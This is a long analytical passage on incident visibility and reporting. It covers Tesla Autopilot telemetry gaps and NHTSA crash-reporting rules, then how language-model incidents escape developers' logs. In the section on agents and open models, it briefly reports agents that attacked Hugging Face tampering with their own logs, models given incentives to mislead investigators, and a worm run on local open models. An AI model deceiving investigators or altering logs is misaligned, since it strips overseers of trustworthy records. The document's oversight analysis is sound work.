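Anthropic eventually found the false police tip in its own records, but a carmaker may never learn of some crashes because its customers own the cars. Uber owned the car that killed Elaine Herzberg and could give investigators its sensor data, whereas Tesla depends largely on *telemetry*, the data that a product sends back to its maker while in use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, examined the gaps in that telemetry while investigating Autopilot. Those gaps are a well-documented example of limited *visibility*, where visibility is how much a company can observe of its system's behaviour and effects after release.

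Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot to improve the warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another into whether the recall had worked.

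### When a car reports its own crash

Tesla is not aware of every Autopilot crash, even among severe ones, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Its servers generally receive crash data only under three conditions:

1. The impact sets off a pyrotechnic device, a small explosive charge that inflates an airbag, tightens a seat belt or raises the hood to protect a pedestrian.
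2. The car's antenna survives the impact.
3. The car has an adequate mobile connection.

NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed, but did not say how many. A harder impact is more likely to set off an airbag but also more likely to break the antenna, so the telemetry can miss severe crashes as well as minor ones.

Facts can also be missing for crashes that Tesla knows about. For 510 of the 956 crashes, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and obtained video and logs for only some. For the others, it rated its confidence in each assessment based on what data Tesla said it had. It classed 131 of the 956 as indeterminate.

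### What the 18 per cent figure means

NHTSA checked national crash data for 2021 and found that airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police recorded. This figure covers cars of every make, and crashes on Autopilot may be more or less severe than average, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla misses. Seat-belt tighteners and the hood device can also trigger a transmission, so the share of crashes that could trigger one is probably higher than 18 per cent. Tesla also hears about crashes from owners, lawyers and the press.

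Failed transmissions and unreported crashes make the gap larger. Suppose 1,000 police-recorded crashes followed the national pattern, with airbags deploying in 180 of them, and only airbags triggered a transmission. If one in ten of those 180 cars had a broken antenna or no connection, Tesla would receive data about 162 crashes. The one-in-ten rate is invented, because NHTSA did not estimate how often transmission fails. The 1,000 crashes also exclude those that nobody reports to the police.

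The 18 per cent figure shows that a system relying on airbag deployment to detect crashes will miss most ordinary crashes, and that the ones it misses will tend to be less severe. Tesla typically calculates its published crash rates as miles driven per pyrotechnic deployment, so they leave out the same crashes.

Minor crashes can still reveal a fault. Electrek reports that NHTSA found 97 crashes involving Actually Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked Tesla to its owner. Almost all caused minor damage, and none of the reports mentioned an airbag deployment. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026, noting that a fraction of 1 per cent of Summon sessions had led to an incident. It could judge the problem minor only because it had learned of these crashes in a way that didn't depend on airbags deploying.

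### The federal reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers, equipment suppliers and operators of self-driving cars to report certain crashes. Only companies that NHTSA names must report, not drivers or independent dealers. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the requirement, says a company must report a crash on a public road if the car's driving automation system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact.

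| Deadline | Driver assistance, such as Autopilot | Self-driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company receives notice | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, or a vehicle that needed towing |
| The 15th of the following month | No report required | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, and some with less |

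A crash that puts a cyclist in hospital without setting off a pyrotechnic device is reportable, but Tesla's telemetry would probably miss it. The order partly makes up for this by defining "notice" to include information from any source, including press reports, complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

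NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to look for crashes they have not heard about. They must update a report when they receive new information, but they need not seek it out. A company that collects less data therefore has less to report. This is a weakness in the order, although carmakers have other reasons to collect data, such as finding faults before customers sue.

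The report form covers the vehicle, the road, the damage and the most severe injury alleged, and has space for a narrative. Two other fields help in judging completeness: "source", which records how the company learned of the crash, and "data availability".

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was in the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. Consumer Reports (2026) objected to this in comments to NHTSA, because the narrative can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. NHTSA still receives the full text, and the company must bracket the words it wants to withhold and justify the request. But if all three fields are withheld, outside readers will learn little about the software's part in the crash.

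According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the 2025 amendment removed the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. The amendment also ended scheduled updates with no new information and most duplicate reports of the same crash. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the amendment significantly eased some duties but kept the basic structure. Allowing four more days to report may delay an urgent response, but it makes little difference to what anyone can learn from the report later.

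The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA has also announced plans for a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*.

### Why a company with better telemetry can look worse

NHTSA's first release of data under the order, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla reported 273 of them, and Honda reported the second most, 90. The Drive published these figures under the headline *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems*, a claim the figures cannot support.

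Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned in its Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers to tell them about crashes. A customer may not file a claim, or may not mention that driver assistance was on. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One has telemetry that detects 60 of them, while the other hears about 15 from customers. The first will report four times as many crashes, even though both had the same number.

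The companies also differ in how many cars they have on the road and how far people drive them with the system on. NHTSA does not require them to report either number, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its data alone. Even with the mileage, a comparison would favour the company that detected a smaller share of its crashes.

None of this shows that Autopilot was safe. NHTSA compared the systems' designs and examined individual crashes instead of relying on crash counts. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with few limits on their use of Autopilot. A regulator that punished companies for high crash counts alone would give them a reason to collect less data.

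### Late reports and missed data

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's crash reporting. NHTSA (2025) had identified numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others gradually. It attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

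NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter dated 25 September 2025, lists 123 reports that Tesla may have filed late. Early information suggested that faulty communication modules in some cars had affected the data Tesla received. NHTSA also had allegations that owners had told Tesla about crashes that the company never reported.

In a revised letter of 10 October, NHTSA also wrote that Tesla had recognised that some of its data sources were not identifying reportable crashes as intended, and had begun going back through "older data". Tesla's servers could therefore hold evidence of a crash for months before any employee knew about it.

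These problems are easy to confuse because outsiders see the same thing in each case, a missing or late report. They need different remedies.

| Problem | Example from Tesla | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The company received no information. | A crash that set off no pyrotechnic device, or broke the antenna | Information from owners, police and insurers |
| It received data, but nobody noticed the crash. | The "older data" | Regular checks that the software still identifies crashes |
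| Employees knew, but the company reported late or not at all. | NHTSA is investigating whether this happened with some owners' claims. | Deadlines and penalties |

A company that does not know about a crash cannot breach the reporting deadline, because the deadline starts only when the company has notice. It is less clear when the deadline started for the older data. The order defines notice as information received in any form, including vehicle reports, so the deadline may start when data reaches the company's servers. Tesla could reasonably reply that nobody can report a crash that its software has not identified. NHTSA asked Tesla for the date it first received notice and, for some reports, the date the first employee was notified.

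NHTSA also asked why Tesla had apparently not reported a crash that killed four people. According to the headline of the news article NHTSA cites, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. That could be a good defence against a claim that Autopilot was defective, but the order requires companies to report even allegations they disagree with.

Tesla's answers were due by 21 November 2025. The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). NHTSA has not announced a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and the technical fault Tesla cited could explain much of the delay.

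### Crash data that Tesla said it could not find

A lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, raised the question of whether Tesla had received data it said it did not have. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

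The plaintiffs' lawyers in a wrongful death suit against Tesla wanted the "collision snapshot", a record of what the car's cameras had detected. Autopilot computers at the time normally uploaded this data to Tesla and then marked the car's own copy for deletion, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*. Tesla said it could not find the data.

The lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had years of experience with Autopilot computers. He told the *Washington Post* that it was "obvious the data was there" (article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review). FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) quotes the *Post*'s report that he found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

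This case is strong evidence that the problem was not a lack of visibility, because the car's telemetry had worked. It is weaker evidence that Tesla hid the data. News Anyway's *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company* (2026), a secondary account, reports that a Tesla manager testified that "somebody at Tesla took an affirmative action to delete it", most likely while deleting files in bulk. If so, Tesla could have deleted the data carelessly and then wrongly told the lawyers that it had never received the full set.

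In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash, and its share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Tesla says that McGee, the driver, was entirely to blame and that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that the company was asking a federal appeals court to set the verdict aside. Neither the verdict nor the appeal is likely to settle why the data went missing, because the jury was deciding who was liable for the crash.

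### How the company learned, how late, and what it would miss

An incident report should state how the company learned of the event. NHTSA's form already includes this question, but Tesla's answers included "Other: Internal Data Process Review" and "Other: Employee Verbal Notification", and NHTSA had to write to Tesla to find out what they meant. Answers chosen from a fixed list would be easier to compare. The list could include automatic telemetry, a later search of stored data, a user's complaint, a press report, a lawsuit and contact from an authority. If a company learns of most of its serious incidents from journalists, its own monitoring is probably poor.

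To show the delay, the report should also give four dates: when the event happened, when data about it reached the company, when an employee first knew of it, and when the company filed the report. Suppose a car crashes and uploads its data on 1 March, an employee finds the data on 10 June, and the company reports the crash on 13 June. That is three days after the employee found the data, but 104 days after the data arrived. NHTSA's public files give dates only by month and year, so outsiders cannot check whether a company met a five-day deadline.

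Finally, the company should describe which events its sensors would miss. Tesla could list the three conditions for a transmission once, then add the dates of any outage or faulty module. Anyone counting its reports could then see which crashes were likely to be absent. But a company can list only the gaps it knows about, and Tesla presumably did not know at first that its software was missing crashes in the older data. A company would therefore also need to compare its records with police reports or insurance claims from time to time.

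## Who sees an incident when a language model runs in other companies' products

Tesla at least receives data from the cars it built, even though its telemetry misses some crashes. Language model developers often sell access to other companies, which build the model into their own products, and some developers let anyone download their model. Different companies may then receive the prompts, the model's answers and the news that something went wrong, and the developer may receive none of them.

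### One wrong answer on four routes

In the invented broadband case, a customer asks on 3 December whether she can still leave her contract for free. The model replies that she has 60 days, although the limit is 14. She cancels, and on 10 January she receives a bill for leaving early. To explain the mistake, an investigator would want her question, the model's answer and the tool log, which records what the model looked up or did. The log might show whether the model misread the right contract or never opened it.

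The developer has the fullest record if she asks in its own app. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users can delete a conversation at any time, and Anthropic then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If she deletes nothing, the conversation may well still exist in January. But the mistaken answer looks like any other helpful one. The developer doesn't have her contract or bill to check the answer against, so it will probably learn of the mistake only if she complains.

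The broadband company's chatbot sends the question through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another company's model. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use for up to 30 days, which may contain prompts and answers. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for Anthropic's API. According to a newer Anthropic page, *API and data retention*, the company by default keeps conversation content only for its most capable models, so 30 days may be a maximum.

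Anthropic can keep an exchange for longer if its software flags a breach of its usage policy, but giving a wrong cancellation period does not breach that policy. Anthropic would therefore have deleted its copy by 2 January, eight days before the bill. The broadband company can keep its own copy for longer. It also holds the tool log if the model searched for her contract on the company's computers. If the model used another firm's tool, that firm's retention policy applies to the data it received.

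Cloud companies also resell models, and who holds the data can vary within a single cloud. On Amazon's cloud, customers can use Anthropic's models through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the data, or through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon processes it.

Some customers arrange for the developer to store nothing, which Anthropic and OpenAI call "zero data retention". The broadband company would then hold the only copy of the conversation, if it kept one, although Anthropic may still keep an exchange if the law requires it to or if its safety software flags the exchange. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any reporting the law requires.

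A customer that wants its data stored in a particular country for legal reasons may also reduce what the model's provider can see. To store data in Japan, Canada or India, for example, an OpenAI customer needs approval for one of two arrangements that exclude nearly all customer content from the abuse logs.

The fourth route is for a company to download the model's weights, if the developer has published them, and run the model on its own servers. The developer then receives no prompts, answers or tool logs. It also cannot withdraw a faulty version from everyone, the way OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

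| Route | Who holds the prompts and answers | Who holds the tool log | How the developer could learn of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | The developer and the user | The developer, for tools it runs | The user complains. |
| API in another firm's product | That firm, and usually the developer for up to 30 days | Whoever runs the tool, often the firm | The firm passes on a complaint. |
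| Cloud reseller | The firm, and either the cloud company or the developer | Whoever runs the tool | The firm or the cloud company passes on a complaint. |
| Zero retention | The firm, if it keeps a copy | Whoever runs the tool | The firm passes on a complaint. |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model, if they keep a copy | Whoever runs the tool | Journalists, researchers or the firm itself |

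On every route except the developer's own app, only the broadband company could have the conversation, the contract and the bill. But it also cut two weeks of tests to launch early, so it has a reason not to volunteer what it knows.

### Agents and open models

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) introduces a policy memo that Matias and Zhang wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab, which studies how algorithms behave collectively. The memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which uses thresholds for training cost and computing power to define which models it covers. Matias and Zhang argue that these thresholds cannot account for AI agents. A small model with access to a company's payment system may be able to do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where it is deployed and which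 tools it can use.

They also argue that open weights make it harder for developers to observe incidents, so reporting should cover the whole supply chain. Their most alarming example is from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Because the models ran locally, no developer's logs would have recorded an attack like this.

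The Toronto worm was a demonstration, so it shows that harm could happen without developers seeing it, but not how often it does. Matias and Zhang's proposal would probably work well for a bank or a broadband company that runs an open model, because a regulator can find these companies and fine them. It would be much less effective against a criminal who runs the same model. Victims would have to report those attacks, and they may not know that an AI model was involved.

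According to the memo, the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The memo recommends infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and warns that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. An agent's own account of an incident is therefore a poor substitute for its logs. Logs are not always reliable either, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with some of theirs.

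### What share of incidents a log review could reach

Suppose a developer logs 60 per cent of its model's use, another 25 per cent goes through arrangements under which nobody retains the data, and the remaining 15 per cent runs on other companies' servers. These shares are invented because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's retention terms give real ones.

If 1,000 incidents happen in proportion to use, 600 of them leave a log the developer can read. If the developer's software recognises 40 per cent of the incidents in its logs, it finds 240. Doubling that share would raise the number to 480, but even a perfect review would find only 600, or 60 per cent of all incidents.

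Deleting logs before anyone checks them lowers the total further. If the developer has deleted the logs for a quarter of the 600 incidents, logs for 450 remain, and software that recognises 40 per cent of those incidents finds 180.

The ceiling also depends on incidents being equally common in every kind of use. If they were twice as common in the unlogged 40 per cent, the logged share of incidents would fall from 60 per cent to 60 ÷ (60 + 80), or about 43 per cent. Organisations that handle medical or financial data have strong reasons to ask for zero retention, and mistakes in their work could be unusually serious. A developer that reports "no incidents in our logs" should therefore also state what share of use the logs cover.

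### What automated monitors miss

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in the company's generative AI cloud services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite. In its other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 per cent, and automated monitors reported the rest.

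The difference is partly due to the generative AI services being new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Their monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services.

Another reason is that a model can fail while the software around it works normally. Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4 per cent of calls to a service fail within an hour. That monitor would count the broadband chatbot's wrong answer as a successful call. In a closer study of severe incidents, they classed 14.5 per cent as "invalid inference", meaning that the service returned a bad result but no error. Users often reported these incidents.

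Making the monitors more sensitive would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. Already, 11.0 per cent of automated alerts about generative AI were false alarms, compared with 3.8 per cent for other services. For people's reports about generative AI, the figure was 6.6 per cent, so these reports deserve at least as much attention as the alerts.

The study is limited as evidence about harm. It counts Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers as "people", and the incidents were mostly slow or failed services rather than injuries or wrong bills. The data also end in February 2024, and Microsoft's monitoring may have improved since. But monitoring that has trouble detecting a service producing gibberish is unlikely to catch a fluent answer that gives the wrong number of days.

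### What reaches the news

Public databases could fill part of the gap because they do not depend on a developer's logs. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the AI Incident Database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in March 2025. Nearly all of its material comes from public sources, mainly news and trade media, so an incident usually needs to interest a journalist before the database can include it.

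This favours some kinds of harm over others. Richards and colleagues say typical entries range from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, and warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. One woman's wrong broadband bill is unlikely to make the news, and 340 wrong bills might not either if each customer thinks only hers is wrong.

The database's editors have tried to get more information from the companies involved. Since early 2023 they have recorded formal responses from developers and deployers, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one. Press reports also rarely explain how a system failed. Richards and colleagues cite the Uber crash in Tempe as an exception. Another researcher could identify 24 sources of risk in that case, including organisational ones, because official investigators had published their findings.

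Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* why some harms are hard to record even when the editors know about them. A popular language model has millions of users, so even a very rare mistake can affect thousands of people. The editors must decide whether to count this as one incident or thousands. They have proposed listing repeated failures with the same cause and similar harm as "variants" of one incident.

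Other incidents, like the harm people attribute to GPT-4o, are hard to date. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm to the families ended.

Ezell and colleagues note that public databases can combine incidents from many companies but lack logs and technical details, while each developer has detailed records only of its own systems. If a news story names the broadband company but not the model it used, the model's developer may read the story without realising that its model was involved.

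### Hospitals missed most harm to their own patients

Incidents can go unreported even when staff are close enough to see them, so developers' distance may not be the main reason reports are missing. Hospital staff are with the patient, yet in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems captured about 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients.

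The inspectors began with patients' medical records instead of incident reports. They identified harm to a sample of people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, who were discharged from hospital in October 2008. Then they asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained those events. Staff had not considered about 62 per cent of the events reportable. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had missed this time.

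The 14 per cent figure cannot be applied to AI, because the technology, the harms and the people who report them are all different. The reasons hospital staff did not report injuries apply more readily. A customer service agent who corrects a wrong bill may see it as an ordinary complaint rather than an AI incident, just as hospital staff saw many injuries as ordinary.

The inspectors' method would also be hard to copy. Hospitals had kept the medical records, so reviewers could examine them long after the patients went home. Doing the same for a chatbot would require a random sample of conversations, with the related complaints and bills. Under a 30-day retention limit, the developer's records would usually be gone before the review began. The broadband company could still review its own records like this, which would be a good way to check its incident count.

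### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

When nobody can review a full set of records, two incomplete lists can be used to estimate the total. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the total.

Suppose a developer logs 80 incidents over a year and a public database lists 60 involving the same model, with 12 appearing in both. The developer therefore knew about 20 per cent of the database's incidents. If it also knew about 20 per cent of all incidents, there were 80 × 60 ÷ 12 = 400 in total.

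The two lists together contain 80 + 60 − 12 = 128 incidents, so an estimated 272 more happened without appearing in either list.

With only 12 matches, chance can change the estimate a lot. Eight matches would have given an estimate of 600, and 16 would have given 300. A standard small-sample version of the formula gives about 380, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 220 to 540. Even the lower end is well above the 128 known incidents, so the calculation would still be useful to a regulator.

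The estimate is reliable only if appearing on one list does not affect an incident's chance of appearing on the other. Developers read the news, so press coverage can put an incident on both lists. Suppose the developer finds the same 80 incidents by itself, then adds 24 more from press stories, and all 24 are also in the public database.

| | Separate lists | Press stories prompt 24 more entries |
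|---|---|---|
| Developer's log | 80 | 104 |
| Public database | 60 | 60 |
| Incidents in both | 12 | 36 |
| Incidents known to anyone | 128 | 128 |
| Estimated total | 400 | 173 |
| Estimated number that nobody recorded | 272 | 45 |

The estimate of unrecorded incidents has fallen by more than 80 per cent, although nobody has discovered a new incident. The developer's log now looks much more complete because part of it is a copy of the other list. If each entry recorded how the company had learned of the incident, an analyst could correct the estimate by leaving out the 24 entries that came from the press. Tesla and other carmakers already have to include this information when they report crashes.

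Other links between the lists are harder to remove. Journalists may pay most attention to a famous chatbot, and its developer may also log that product most thoroughly. This would produce too many matches and an estimate that is too low. If journalists mostly wrote about other companies' products, which the developer cannot see, this would produce too few matches and an estimate that is too high. A third list, such as insurance claims, would help statisticians test for these links.

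Incidents that could not appear on either list are a more serious problem. If a customer pays a wrong bill without complaint, neither the developer nor a journalist has any trace of the error. It is safest to treat the estimate as covering only the kinds of incident that had a real chance of appearing on at least one list.

The lists must also count incidents in the same way. If the developer logs 340 conversations and the database has one entry for the broadband company's mistake, an analyst has to decide whether that is one match or 340. A shared incident identifier would help, as would the model version and dates that several current report forms already request.

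### Getting reports from the people who know

The customer who receives the bill is the first person who could report the incident, but she needs somewhere to report it. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found explicit reporting channels in only six. Companies may do more in practice than they publish. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users include a conversation's ID when they report a problem, so staff can find the matching log.

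That works in OpenAI's own app, but the broadband customer probably does not know whose model answered her. The chatbot could display the developer's name, a reference number and a button for reporting a wrong answer. Anthropic keeps data from submitted feedback for five years, which would be plenty of time to investigate. However, this does not cover complaints made to the broadband company that never reach Anthropic.

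Deployers could search their own complaints and refunds to find some errors that users never report to the developer, so they should have a duty to tell the developer about serious or repeated errors. OpenAI's terms already require zero-retention customers to meet any legal reporting duties, but they add no duty to report errors that the law doesn't require anyone to report, which probably include a misstated cancellation period.

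A report from one deployer could help many others. If the same model also misstates contract terms for a gas supplier and a gym, only the developer can notice the pattern. If a model's weights are open, there may be no developer willing to collect such reports, so a public body or an industry group would need to.

GovAI wants a reliable way to tell whose agent took an action. Each agent could carry an identifier giving the model's version and the company responsible, so that the operator of a website the agent damaged would know whom to contact.

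Few developers publish plans for tracing how their models behave in other companies' products. Sidhu and colleagues found clear commitments only from Microsoft, which offers customers a tool for monitoring applications and agents, and NVIDIA, which embeds watermarks in its models' output. Neither approach solves the tracing problem for open-weight models, because someone who controls the software can usually remove an identifier. Identifiers are most useful for tracing honest companies' mistakes, which are still a large part of the problem.

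Finally, the companies must be able to combine their records. The developer may have the model's reasoning, the broadband company has the contract lookup, and another firm may have run one of the tools. If all three recorded the same reference number for each request, an investigator could reconstruct the sequence of events. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store logs with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers, and keep them longer where mistakes could be severe, such as when an agent helps someone with financial decisions.

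### The privacy objection

Keeping more logs puts privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies use them to work on confidential documents. Hackers can steal stored conversations, and a court may order a company to hand them over. Zero retention is a sensible protection against both.

Removing names does not fully solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data. They acknowledge that collecting as little personal data as possible conflicts directly with keeping enough to trace how an incident happened.

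Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for customers whose data is otherwise not retained. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that its staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, for example when safety software has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stays with the cloud company.

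Anthropic argues that some attacks are only visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. Software that checks each request separately, without keeping a record, could miss the pattern. This is a good reason to retain data to catch misuse, but retention is less helpful for catching ordinary mistakes. The broadband customer's conversation would contain nothing suspicious, and Anthropic would probably delete it before her bill arrived.

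OpenAI also offers a form of zero retention that includes automated safety monitoring and lets the customer control the storage. This reduces the number of people who can read a conversation, but the software still finds only what its designers built it to detect. The descriptions of these protections come from the two companies themselves, so customers with very sensitive data may reasonably want an outside audit before relying on the protections.

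Both developers already make exceptions to zero retention for serious harm. OpenAI keeps images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. A similar exception could apply when someone reports an injury or a large financial loss. The deployer would ask the developer to preserve that conversation before the normal deletion date, and the developer would delete other conversations on schedule. This exception would not help with the bill of 10 January unless the broadband company had kept its own copy, so deployers should probably keep records for at least as long as customers have to complain.

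Much of the most useful information is not private. The broadband company could tell the developer that a particular model version gave 340 customers the wrong cancellation period in December, without sending any conversations. Privacy is a strong objection to letting developers store everything that passes through other companies' products, but a much weaker objection to requiring a deployer to report a harm it already knows about.

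## Report fields for organisational pressure and visibility, filled in for one incident

A duty to report a known harm achieves little if the form contains the wrong questions. Five of the investigations described so far suggest which questions to include, because they uncovered very different amounts about the organisations involved.

| Case | Who investigated | How they got evidence | What they recorded about pressure |
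|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | A presidential commission | Sworn testimony, memos and test records | The planned flight rate, overtime and shortages of parts |
| *Columbia* | An investigation board | NASA's documents and 200 formal interviews | A fixed launch date, which the board judged had influenced a decision |
| Uber test car | The National Transportation Safety Board | Subpoena power, and Uber's cooperation | Uber's wish to run more cars |
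| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Its own records | Nothing |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, and two outside groups that it invited | OpenAI's records, with limits on what the outsiders could examine | Nothing |

In all five cases, someone inside the organisation had noticed a warning before the harm. Legal power alone does not explain why some investigators recorded much more about pressure than others. The National Transportation Safety Board could have subpoenaed Uber's schedule, but its report contains no launch date. Investigators in the two NASA inquiries asked about schedules directly and published what they found. In the three AI cases, journalists found a commercial goal or a concern about release dates that the official accounts lacked, so somebody in each company had the information.

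These cases all attracted unusual attention, so they can't show how often pressure contributes to AI incidents. The Tesla inquiry dealt with missing crash data rather than release decisions, so it is more useful for deciding what a form should record about visibility.

### Three methods that reach organisational causes

AcciMap is a chart of an accident's causes, which Jens Rasmussen developed from his work on how organisations move towards accidents. The analyst writes the harmful outcome at the bottom and places each contributing factor at one of six levels, from equipment up to government policy. The analyst then draws arrows from causes to effects and checks whether each one makes sense. In *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, Igene, Johnson and Long (2021) tested a simpler, four-level version. They drew solid boxes around factors that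 had evidence and dashed boxes around inferences, which is good practice for any incident report.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a coded list of 19 categories of accident causes. Analysts usually apply it after an investigation to sort the causes that investigators have already found. The categories belong to the four levels that Ezell and colleagues described, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. Coding the causes lets analysts count them across many accidents.

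The engineer Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). The analyst maps who was supposed to control each hazard and what feedback they received, then looks for controls that failed. For each failure, the analyst asks what the people in charge knew and why their decision made sense to them at the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the belief that an accident has a single root cause, which Rasmussen also rejected.

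Here is one plausible way to apply the three methods to the Uber crash.

| Fact | AcciMap level | HFACS level | What CAST would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona had no specific safety requirements for tests with an operator on board. | Government | None, because the list stops at the organisation | Who was supposed to control the risk to the public? |
| Uber put one operator in each car instead of two. | Company management | Organisational influences | Why did managers think one person could do both jobs? |
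| Supervisors rarely watched the recordings of operators. | Operational management | Unsafe supervision | Why did this feedback not reach anyone? |
| The operator streamed a television show. | People and physical events | Unsafe act | What did she expect the car to do without her? |

AcciMap is the best of the three for showing how a rival's launch or a weak law affected a company. CAST is better for examining a decision such as OpenAI's choice to trust user ratings over its testers, because analysts using it have to explain why the choice seemed reasonable. HFACS suits a regulator with hundreds of reports to compare.

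### How far investigators agree

These methods would be more useful if two people applying the same one to an accident reached the same answer. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, trained 30 safety practitioners and had them analyse the Uber crash twice, four weeks apart. They measured agreement with a hit rate, roughly the share of one analysis that another matches, and treated anything above 0.8 as acceptable.

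When ten experienced participants were compared with one another, the median hit rate was 0.57 for CAST and 0.42 for AcciMap. Participants were not very consistent with themselves either. Across all 30, the average match between a person's first and second analysis was 0.54 for CAST and 0.56 for AcciMap. With AcciMap, the ten were much more likely to agree on a factor's level in the organisation (0.57) than on the arrows showing what caused what (0.27).

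The researchers gave participants the contributing factors in advance, 37 for AcciMap and 17 for CAST. Real investigators also have to find the factors, so they have more to disagree about, though they would have more than the hour participants got for each method. CAST users had fewer factors to place and no arrows to draw, which may explain some of CAST's advantage. An earlier study by the same team, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), compared analyses with an expert's and found that neither method was accurate enough.

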